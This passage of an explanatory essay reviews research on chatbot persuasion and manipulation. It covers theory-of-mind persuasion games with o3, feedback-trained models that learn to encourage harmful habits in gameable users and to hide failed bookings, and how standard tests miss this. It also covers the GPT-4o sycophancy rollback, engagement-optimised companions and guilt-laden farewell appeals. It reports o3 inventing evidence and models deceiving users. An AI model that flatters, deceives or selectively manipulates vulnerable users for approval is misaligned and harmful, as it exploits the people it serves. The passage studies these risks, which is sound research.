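| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% (202) | 6% (about 200) |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 22% (199) | 65% (about 200) |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% (44) | 51% (43) |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 35% (62) | 66% (35) |
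| Person with their own values | Hidden | 37% (57) | 43% (23) |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 54% (48) | 94% (18) |

When the bot's values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance, while the 124 human persuaders, recruited online, clearly beat chance. When the values were visible, o3 won about three times as often as people did. It could evidently work out which facts would persuade a target whose values it knew, but it was bad at finding out what those values were.

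The number of questions that people and o3 asked fits this explanation. In the hidden condition, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and stated 2.5 facts per game, while o3 asked 4.7 and stated 5.3. In one game, o3 spent three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up AI development and raise public trust. When o3 then asked the bot about these effects, the bot replied that it disliked both.

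The human result is less impressive than it sounds. Some participants never won a game, and the group as a whole did no better when shown the target's values. The human data come from an earlier paper by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* They note that a player may have to keep track of 17 pieces of information, and they suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions.

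### Human targets

In the second experiment, which had 152 participants, some people were persuaders and the rest replaced the bot as targets. Each target was assigned a set of values and could earn a dollar for choosing the proposal that best fit them. In the third experiment, with 79 participants, targets first answered a survey about their own views and then chose the proposal they preferred. Persuaders could now try to change what targets cared about as well as what they knew.

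With human targets, o3 did better than human persuaders in every condition, but the difference was statistically significant only when the values were revealed. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3's success rate was 51% and the human persuaders' was 34%, but with so few games the difference could easily be luck.

The 94% figure needs the most caution because it comes from only 18 games, of which o3 won 17. In the third experiment, Moore and colleagues excluded 224 of 422 games because the target's first choice didn't match the values in the survey. After they corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, o3's advantage over people in the revealed condition fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). When they included the excluded games, the advantage was clear in both conditions. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that o3 was the better persuader,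 though it probably doesn't succeed 94% of the time.

### Whether rhetoric replaced mind-reading

Moore and colleagues conclude that people can be persuaded without planning theory of mind, for example through rhetoric, and that o3 is very good at this. For their best evidence, they worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after each conversation with a human target. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of people but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%, so both o3 and the human persuaders rarely succeeded by finding the two necessary facts.

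Tie-breaking, rather than rhetoric, explains part of the difference. The bot always resolved a tie against the persuader, but nobody told the human targets to do the same. In the school example, a person who hears only that A increases choice sees A and C tied at 1, and may well choose A because the other player wants it. In the second experiment, the human targets made the same choice as the bot in 61% of games and an equally good one in another 20%. In the remaining 19% they made a better choice, because some games had an option that suited both players better than the one the target started with. They practically never made a worse one. Judged by the values they had to act on, they were cooperating, and o3 wasn't talking them into bad decisions.

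The published conversations also show o3 inventing evidence. In a game about school lunches, it told the target that a longer menu would waste 15 to 20% of the food. In one about ocean energy, it said that analysts expected local incomes to rise 12% in five years. The game supplied neither figure. The bot target ignored such additions, but a human target had no way to check them. Winning someone over with invented evidence is clearly manipulation on the trickery account. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often o3 did this or how many games it won as a result.

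The amount o3 wrote doesn't seem to explain its success. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over debaters came mainly from supplying more information, and in these games o3 stated about twice as many facts as people did, in messages more than twice as long. But in the second experiment, o3's advantage remained after Moore and colleagues adjusted for both the number of facts and the length of the messages, and longer messages tended to be less successful. Something about what o3 wrote must have mattered, but the experiments weren't designed to identify it.

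o3 also took account of what people wanted. Earlier in the same conversation about ocean energy, the target had said that the health of the oceans mattered most, and o3's next message presented its proposal as the obvious choice for someone who put the oceans first. Using a person's stated wish to choose an argument is a simple kind of mind-reading. It doesn't require the persuader to realise that it is missing information and plan how to get it. With human targets, o3 rarely had to do this because people tend to volunteer what they care about, and it asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition of the second experiment.

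The experiments therefore support the conclusion that a persuader can do well with people even if it is bad at uncovering what a guarded target believes and wants. They don't show that rhetoric can replace reasoning about the other person's mind. Moore and colleagues say o3 may have failed against the bot because it was weak at planning or keeping track of information, or because it was poorly suited to a partner that gives so little in response.

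### One model and one game

o3 dates from April 2025, so its failure may say little about current models. No other research group seems to have published a replication of MindGames, with o3 or with anything newer. The closest thing to one is the 2025 study by largely the same team, which found the same pattern in OpenAI's earlier o1-preview. That model won 78% of games when the bot's values were revealed but did not clearly beat chance when they were hidden. The two studies share their human data, so the second adds evidence about models but not about people.

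The earlier study suggests that the weakness could be fairly easy to fix. When the researchers showed o1-preview an example of a successful game, its success rate in the hidden condition rose from about 20% to 60%. When they replaced free conversation with a fixed menu that let it either ask a question or state a fact, the rate rose to 80%. Each test used only 20 games, and a simple hint about asking questions didn't have the same effect. Still, o1-preview could use the answers once it asked for them. Moore and colleagues take the failure to ask as a sign that models don't represent other minds as people do. It could also be because developers train chatbots mostly to answer questions.

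Newer models do better on related tests. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create beliefs through actions instead of words. For example, a model might have to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that one character, Olivia, wrongly believes the coffee machine is in the kitchen. On 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48%. The 40 human participants scored between the two. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, succeeded on one task.

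This is good evidence that models have become better at planning what others will believe. But the task resembles the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 already did well. The characters go where the model sends them, and they have no wishes that it needs to discover. GPT-5 was also less consistent than people when the setting of the same problem changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding reception.

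*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the missing ability, because the models had to infer an opponent's strategy from its moves. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a computer program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The program adapts to what the player seems to expect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored above the human average and adjusted to opponents that reasoned at different depths.

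However, a model can do well in such games without correctly predicting its opponent's moves. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average earnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round, even though its predictions were worse than guessing. The instruction must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model change its choices more often, since players who switched more tended to earn more.

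Neither study required a model to identify what information it lacked about someone and ask for it. Running the hidden condition of MindGames on a current model would be cheap because the target is a bot. If the model passed, researchers could check whether it persuaded more people than o3 did. A clear improvement would support the growth view, that better models will become more influential partly by understanding people better. If there were no improvement, planning theory of mind would seem to be a separate skill that matters little for ordinary persuasion.

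One model that can persuade people without being able to reason about their minds is enough to show that persuasion doesn't require this skill, so o3's age matters less to this claim. But o3 may have had the skill and failed to use it with an unhelpful bot.

### What a companion already knows

A companion chatbot's situation is usually closer to the revealed condition than the hidden one. Ines has already told Theo about her divorce and that she hates letting people down. Theo's model doesn't need to draw this out of her, so o3's main weakness would matter less.

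It is less certain how much knowing a target's values would help. With targets who had assigned values, o3's success rate rose from 51% to 66% when it could see those values, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With targets who used their own values, it rose from 43% to 94%, but that increase was no longer statistically significant when Moore and colleagues included the games they had excluded. Larger trials of personalised messages give a better estimate of the benefit.

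MindGames also measures a choice between policies, while much of what worries critics of companion apps is simpler. A model can write the reply about sitting alone in the dark without working out which of nine facts Ines is missing.

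## Does training on user approval produce manipulation?

Theo's model may have learned that reply because earlier users kept typing, or tapped a heart, when a companion sounded lonely. People who blame the design of companion apps tend to look for the employee who chose a manipulative tactic, while those who blame training think the tactic can appear without anyone choosing it, as long as the company rewards the model for pleasing its users.

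### How approval can reward harm

Training on user approval makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely, but the training software receives only the rating, not the reason for it. A user may have tapped thumbs-up because the advice was good, because it was flattering, or because a lie hid a problem that she would discover the next day.

One common method is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which works with single ratings. For each rated reply, it tries to make this quantity small:

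1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reply is than it was under the original model, and z measures how far the model has drifted from the original overall. The constant β sets how sensitive the quantity is to these changes, and the function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1, z is zero and training has doubled the probability of a reply, so r is about 0.69. The quantity then falls from 0.5 to 0.483 if the user liked the reply and rises to 0.517 if she disliked it. The formula does not take into account whether the reply was true or did her any good.

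A model can get even higher ratings by treating users differently. Suppose 98 of every 100 users rate honest advice 8 out of 10 and harmful encouragement 3, while the other two rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9. Giving everyone honest advice averages 7.92, and giving everyone encouragement averages 3.12. Giving the 98 honest advice and the two encouragement averages 8.02, the highest of the three. A company that tracked only the average would think it had slightly improved the product.

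### Four simulated settings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained open-weight chatbot from Meta, and used four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a harmful habit and wants to go on with it | To encourage the habit |
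| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. Llama wasn't a realistic enough user in the advice setting, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini there instead. In each round, they counted the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model being tested on them with KTO, and collected new conversations from the updated model. They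 stopped when the scores no longer rose.

In the first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning the chatbot could get good feedback from them by harmful means. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more cards. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep people from noticing.

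The speed surprised the researchers, because KTO can reinforce only what a model already writes, and safety training had made such replies rare. Small differences between fairly harmless replies seem to have been enough to start the change. If a slightly more indulgent answer scores slightly better, the next round of training starts from a slightly more indulgent model.

In the advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The booking setting is much more realistic, apart from a tool that fails every time, because most people would thank a chatbot for confirming their flight if they couldn't see that it hadn't been booked.

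### How the model picked out gameable users

Few people who ask a chatbot for help with gambling would reward it for telling them to gamble more. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in the therapy setting with a mix of gameable and other users. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent people who made their own decisions.

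Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving nearly everyone else suitable advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at that level.

A profile that calls someone gullible is a very strong hint. The researchers tried weaker ones, with half of the users gameable:

- When they removed the profile but the user's message made the difference fairly clear, the model learned to target gameable users faster than before.
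- When the messages made the difference hard to see, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- When both kinds of user began with the same message, the model had to work out the difference from the conversation. It encouraged harm in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
- When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the model learned that users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue weren't. It learned this faster than it had with the gullible profiles.

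The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful at first, so that it took longer to learn that harmful replies were rewarded.

The colour experiment also suggests that a model can exploit users without theory of mind. Reasoning about a woman's beliefs and wishes would not show that her lucky red armband means she will be grateful for encouragement to gamble. The model exploited her using a correlation it had learned from the ratings. A companion app could do the same with a more meaningful trait. If users who hate letting people down stay longer after a plea, training could connect the two even without any understanding of why the plea works.

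Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and was often willing to deceive the user for that supposed benefit. This looks like the kind of planning that Carroll and colleagues called intent in 2023. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its reply, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

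### Why standard tests missed the change

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In one standard test, a user asks quiz questions, sometimes hinting at an answer, and the tester measures how much the hint changes the model's accuracy. In another, the user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and sometimes says they wrote it or like it. In a common toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences and software scores the completions for offensive language.

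Williams and colleagues ran all three on their trained models. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the trained models scored no differently from the original.

The researchers had expected the tests to work, because the harmful behaviour often spread from one setting to another. But a quiz question gives no sign of whether the person asking it is a dependent gambler, so a model that targets such people has no cue to behave differently. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger and that attackers usually plant on purpose. Here, the behaviour came from training on ordinary ratings.

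To find such behaviour, testers need conversations like those in the training data, including any information the app has about its users. Companies have this data, but outsiders usually don't. Someone who opens a new account on a companion app and chats sensibly for an hour may see only the behaviour that sensible users get.

### Remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety training to every round, using public collections of replies that people had judged for harmfulness. This did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material, but it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A company that took this precaution and checked the usual benchmarks would conclude that its model had become safer.

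They then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off, and a version that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, sometimes with a question as mild as whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A user would eventually discover a false confirmation, perhaps at the airport, but might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip to hide an error.

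The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, it missed subtle steering, even though for bookings the researchers had told it that the user couldn't see the tool and that hiding an error counted as deception. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. The second failure is harder to correct, because even a filter that judges each conversation accurately can leave a training set that teaches the model harmful behaviour.

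### The objection that the users were invented

A sceptic can object that the experiment was circular, because the researchers instructed one language model to play people who reward bad advice, and a second model learned to give them bad advice. Real users might find the encouragement creepy, or never rate the responses.

Williams and colleagues reply that their aim was to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it is, and that a small minority of gameable users is enough. They expect there to be such a minority because people like to hear that they are right, rate replies before they see the consequences, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Some may also reward bad behaviour deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, have since found that ratings from a single ordinary user can change what a feedback-trained model says to everyone.

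Running the experiment on real people would be hard to justify, because it would mean repeatedly retraining a harmful chatbot therapist on its patients. Williams and colleagues point instead to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Evaluators should be harder to game than users, because a model usually has no information about the individual evaluator and can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share.

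Newer evidence from real ratings supports this reply. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to sort conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by whether they might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The software flagged chats in which Claude agreed that people were plotting against the user, for example, or wrote every message the user sent to a romantic interest. Users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. A preference model, which predicts what people will approve of and supplies the reward in training, sometimes gave a higher score to the riskier response, although its developers had trained it to favour honest, harmless ones.

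Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted said later in the same conversation that they regretted it. But most of those who acted on false beliefs with Claude's support still held those beliefs, and people who don't recognise a harm won't rate the conversation lower because of it. Distortion of reality was the most common severe problem, and the potential for it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues studied users' ratings but didn't experiment on training, so they can't say whether training on approval caused Claude's behaviour. Many users also got exactly what they asked for, so "manipulation" is a poor word for much of this behaviour.

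It is therefore reasonable to believe that gameable users exist, but it is less clear whether their ratings are frequent enough to shape a commercial model. Every simulated conversation received a score, whereas most real replies receive no rating. The simulated conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. The researchers tried up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and the models didn't become much more harmful than in short conversations. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, so the result doesn't depend on a single model.

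### Rewarding longer chats

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research optimised the chatbots in its companion app, Chai, for engagement. The company started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that it had trained further on novels. It left this model unchanged and added a much smaller one that scored possible replies. For each message, GPT-J wrote four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score.

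The scoring model learned from what users had done in earlier conversations. One version predicted whether the user would keep chatting, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and a third combined the two. The company tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose app had no scoring model.

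| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 users would otherwise have come back on day 30, a rise of 30.3% means about 13 did. In other tests, scoring replies lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

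Of the three versions, the one that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back. This gives some support to the argument that keeping users in a conversation longer can hurt the business over a month, though all three versions beat the ordinary app on both conversation length and return visits.

The definition of success matters more for manipulation. In the combined version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user then sent at least two more messages. Suppose a user says goodnight. If the chatbot tells her to sleep well and she puts her phone down, the reply counts as a failure, but it counts as a success if the chatbot says it will sit alone in the dark and she writes two more messages to comfort it. The scoring model would learn to score the plea higher if such cases were common enough in its data.

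Irvine and colleagues don't report whether this happened. They measured engagement but didn't study how the content of the replies had changed, so their paper isn't evidence that Chai's chatbots manipulated anyone. Chai released the training data, which consists of 50 million partial conversations and the number of messages the user sent after each one. Outside researchers could collect the chatbots' replies to goodbyes and compare how often pleas to stay and plain farewells counted as successes.

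### Rewarding hearts

Meta used a different signal for its general assistant, Meta AI, and got nearly the opposite behaviour at goodbye. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model to predict which replies would receive a "love" reaction, a heart users can attach to a message. They then trained Llama-3-70B, a model nearly nine times the size of the one in the simulations, to earn hearts as well as high scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version of the model answered at least a million prompts from real users.

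Before this training, only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. Giving hearts a moderate weight in training raised the rate by 9.7%, and a heavier weight raised it by 28%, to about 1.28 in 1,000. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are what people use companion apps for.

The model also began saying goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version. In one case, that version repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

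Han and colleagues say that the method maintained helpfulness and safety. At best, that fairly describes the moderate version, whose helpfulness score fell by 4%. The heavily trained version's score fell by 16%, and both versions also did somewhat worse on safety. The scoring model sometimes marked down justified refusals too, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

This large test with real users confirmed part of the mechanism. The model learned to raise approval by saying goodbye too often, which nobody had asked it to do. Early goodbyes are annoying but hardly manipulative. The researchers read sample conversations and measured their tone, but they didn't look for manipulation or for different treatment of vulnerable users.

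Chai's and Meta's results fit the product view fairly well. Both companies rewarded what users did, but one company's signal penalised replies that let the user end the conversation, while the other's favoured them. Employees chose both signals, though not every behaviour that followed.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

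OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In an early assessment, the company said that this reward and several other changes had each looked useful but had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of the user made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

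Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small share of its users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that these users preferred the updated model's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking, but OpenAI went ahead because the figures from users were good. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

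OpenAI had been relying on signals of user approval for some time. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Some employees had warned that overusing the data could make the model unsafe. One person who had worked on the model said the effect on daily use was "like a 'wow' bump".

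This is good evidence that training on approval can push a chatbot towards behaviour its developer has told it to avoid. The size of the effect is unknown, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery that makes someone believe a bad business idea is brilliant also fits the trickery account of manipulation. But the update flattered people generally, so this case doesn't confirm that commercial models learn to single out gameable users.

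Sceptics expect real users to object to manipulation, and in this case many did, within days. OpenAI withdrew the most obviously sycophantic version but went back to the March update, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries say was also sycophantic, and that model remained the default for months. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained about its colder tone that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Just before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. They may simply have enjoyed it, but a preference held by a very small share of users can still involve a great many people.

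OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and later said it had limited the influence of user feedback on training, though it didn't stop using that feedback. According to OpenAI, users' preferences help train the part of GPT-5 that decides which model answers a question. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return each day, week or month, though it doesn't judge success by time spent. In a December 2025 memo quoted by the Wall Street Journal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

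### What companies would have to disclose

Some companion app companies have publicly described their training, but there are few public measurements of how it changed their chatbots' behavior. Chai has explained its scoring model, and Luka told the Italian regulator that it used reactions and ratings to improve Replika. Neither account includes figures for how often the chatbots pleaded with users before and after training.

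Some of the evidence may also be about OpenAI rather than the company that runs Replika, because Replika used OpenAI's technology in its earlier years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff argued over companionship and emotional manipulation before the two companies parted ways. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told them that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

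When a companion chatbot pleads with a user who says goodbye, the plea may come from the text the model was first trained on, the persona prompt, later training, or software that picks replies or sends stock lines. A company that has kept earlier versions of its model could separate these causes. It would send the same thousand goodbyes to the versions from before and after approval training, with and without the persona prompt, and with the other software switched off.

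If, with the persona prompt in place, 4% of replies plead before the training and 20% after it, the model learned most of its pleading in training. If the rate is 20% both before and after training but falls to 4% without the prompt, the prompt's instructions are mainly responsible, even if they ask only for affection and never mention guilt. If the model hardly ever pleads in any of these tests but the live app often does, the company should check its prewritten lines and the software that picks replies. Training and the prompt could also both contribute, because training might teach the model to plead only when a prompt tells it to be affectionate.

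A rise in pleading after training wouldn't show which reward caused it. To find out, the company would have to disclose which user actions it rewarded and how heavily, then check whether a copy retrained without the approval reward pleaded much less. Results from tests on live users and any staff warnings would show whether the company knew about the pleading when it released the model.

The company should also report the counts separately for different kinds of user, including those whose chats or saved notes suggest that they are dependent on the app. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and the model pleads in 20% of its goodbyes to them but never with anyone else. If all users say goodbye equally often, the model pleads in only 0.4% of goodbyes overall.

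## Do guilt and other appeals at parting keep users talking?

A parting appeal is a message that targets a user's feelings when she says goodbye. Outsiders can rarely tell why a chatbot sends one, but anyone can say goodbye to an app and read the reply. De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 such replies in 2025, then ran experiments to test whether the appeals in them keep people talking.

The researchers studied goodbyes because they signal to the app that the user is about to leave. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that only about 11% to 20% of users said goodbye when leaving, depending on the data set. On some apps, the share rose to more than half after longer conversations, so parting appeals probably reach the most involved users more often than other users.

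### The farewell audit

In the audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four casual messages with a companion, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers saved the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. On Replika they made a new profile for each conversation so the app couldn't draw on earlier ones, and on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI they picked popular characters at random. The replies came from real products, but no human user was trying to leave in these exchanges, which De Freitas and colleagues call "real farewells" in their abstract.

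Two of the researchers then read the replies and marked the manipulative ones. Manipulative replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, the wellness app. The widely quoted average of 37.4% leaves Flourish out, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Some press reports, such as Tangermann's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots*, give 43%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper.

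The researchers sorted the appeals into six tactics. The counts below are out of the 1,000 replies from the five apps that used these tactics. They add up to more than 374 because some replies combined two tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Guilt | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 79 |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
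| Curiosity hook | An offer to show a selfie taken that day | 58 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as before | 12 |

The two readers agreed almost every time, so they applied the same rules, but the rules could still be wrong. The rules counted a reply as manipulative if it asked where the user was going or ignored the goodbye, but a friend might well ask the same question, and the chatbot may have missed the goodbye. Without those two categories, at least 29% of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative. Outright guilt, the tactic Replika's critics talk about most, appeared in about 8% of replies across the five apps.

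The result for Flourish supports the product view, at least in showing that a companion app can let users leave without an appeal. It made no appeals in 200 goodbyes, so its true rate is unlikely to be much above 1.5%. Among the other five apps, the link to revenue is less clear. PolyBuzz and Talkie carry ads and used appeals most often, but Chai also carries ads and used appeals least often, even though the company had selected replies by whether they kept users writing. The researchers tested Chai through a programming interface, which may not run all the software that the app does.

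Some of the variation may come from the characters themselves. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, and one written to be jealous might grab a departing user by the arm even if the company doesn't want it to. The company is still responsible for what it lets characters do when a user leaves, but the audit is weak evidence about who wrote the pleas or who intended them to keep users talking.

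After four exchanges an app has almost no information about its user, so these appeals were generic or nearly so. The audit can't show whether apps use more of them on people who find it hard to refuse. It may also understate what happens later in a conversation. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play companions, and the share of conversations with unsafe behaviour rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. But they had instructed their simulated users to draw out bad behaviour, and "unsafe" covered 13 kinds of harm, including hate speech and manipulation. The difference between models playing the same characters is more useful for interpreting the audit. Averaged over all conversation lengths, the unsafe share was 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. An app that has changed its model since 2025 could therefore make such appeals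 much more or much less often than it did in the audit.

### Six replies to the same goodbye

For the main experiment, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 people to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. When the time was up, the researchers told each person to send a farewell, chosen from three versions of "I'm heading off". Jessie answered with one of six replies, assigned at random. One wished the person a calm and peaceful day, and the other five each used a different tactic from the audit. The researchers didn't test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, although the Harvard Gazette writes that all six worked. People could then press a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They earned a little more for staying, but didn't know this until afterwards.

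The table gives the averages after Jessie's reply. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people only read a goodbye and the reply to it, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 | 46 |
| Guilt | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 | 70 |
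| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 | 48 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 | 60 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 | 74 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 | 43 |

All five appeals kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did on every measure, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The guilt appeal ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") had the smallest effect. The curiosity hook, in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing, had by far the largest effect on the number of messages people sent and the time they stayed.

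The hook is the source of the headline that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times. The figure refers to messages, and it is the increase divided by the neutral average:

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

The number is so large mainly because people who get a polite, neutral goodbye hardly ever write again. If that group had sent one message each, the same 3.4 extra messages would have been an increase of about three times. The hook kept people talking 82 seconds longer than the neutral reply did, and the guilt appeal kept them 26 seconds longer.

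Whether 82 seconds matters depends on how often it happens. Every night for a year, it would add up to about eight hours if the hook never lost its effect. The effect would probably fade, because users would notice a companion announcing one more thing every evening, but nobody has measured how quickly.

How long people stayed also varied widely. In the guilt group the standard deviation was 91 seconds, more than twice the mean, so many people must have left almost at once while a few stayed for several minutes. The experiment shows that the appeals work on groups of ordinary people, which is a weaker claim than De Freitas's statement to the Harvard Gazette that "no one should feel like they're immune to this".

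The neutral reply may also make the appeals look stronger than a fairer comparison would, because it closes the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" practically requires an answer. If Jessie had asked a friendly question about the person's plans for the evening, some people would have answered that too, and few would call the question manipulative. Without such a comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of the emotional content from the ordinary habit of replying when asked to.

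### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when Jessie answered their goodbye. The researchers checked whether any of these feelings could explain the longer conversations. A feeling could explain them only if the appeal changed it and people who felt it more also kept talking longer.

Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any appeal, including the one designed to cause guilt. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after every appeal, but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent short retorts rather than having longer conversations. After the guilt appeal, curiosity seems to have made people leave sooner.

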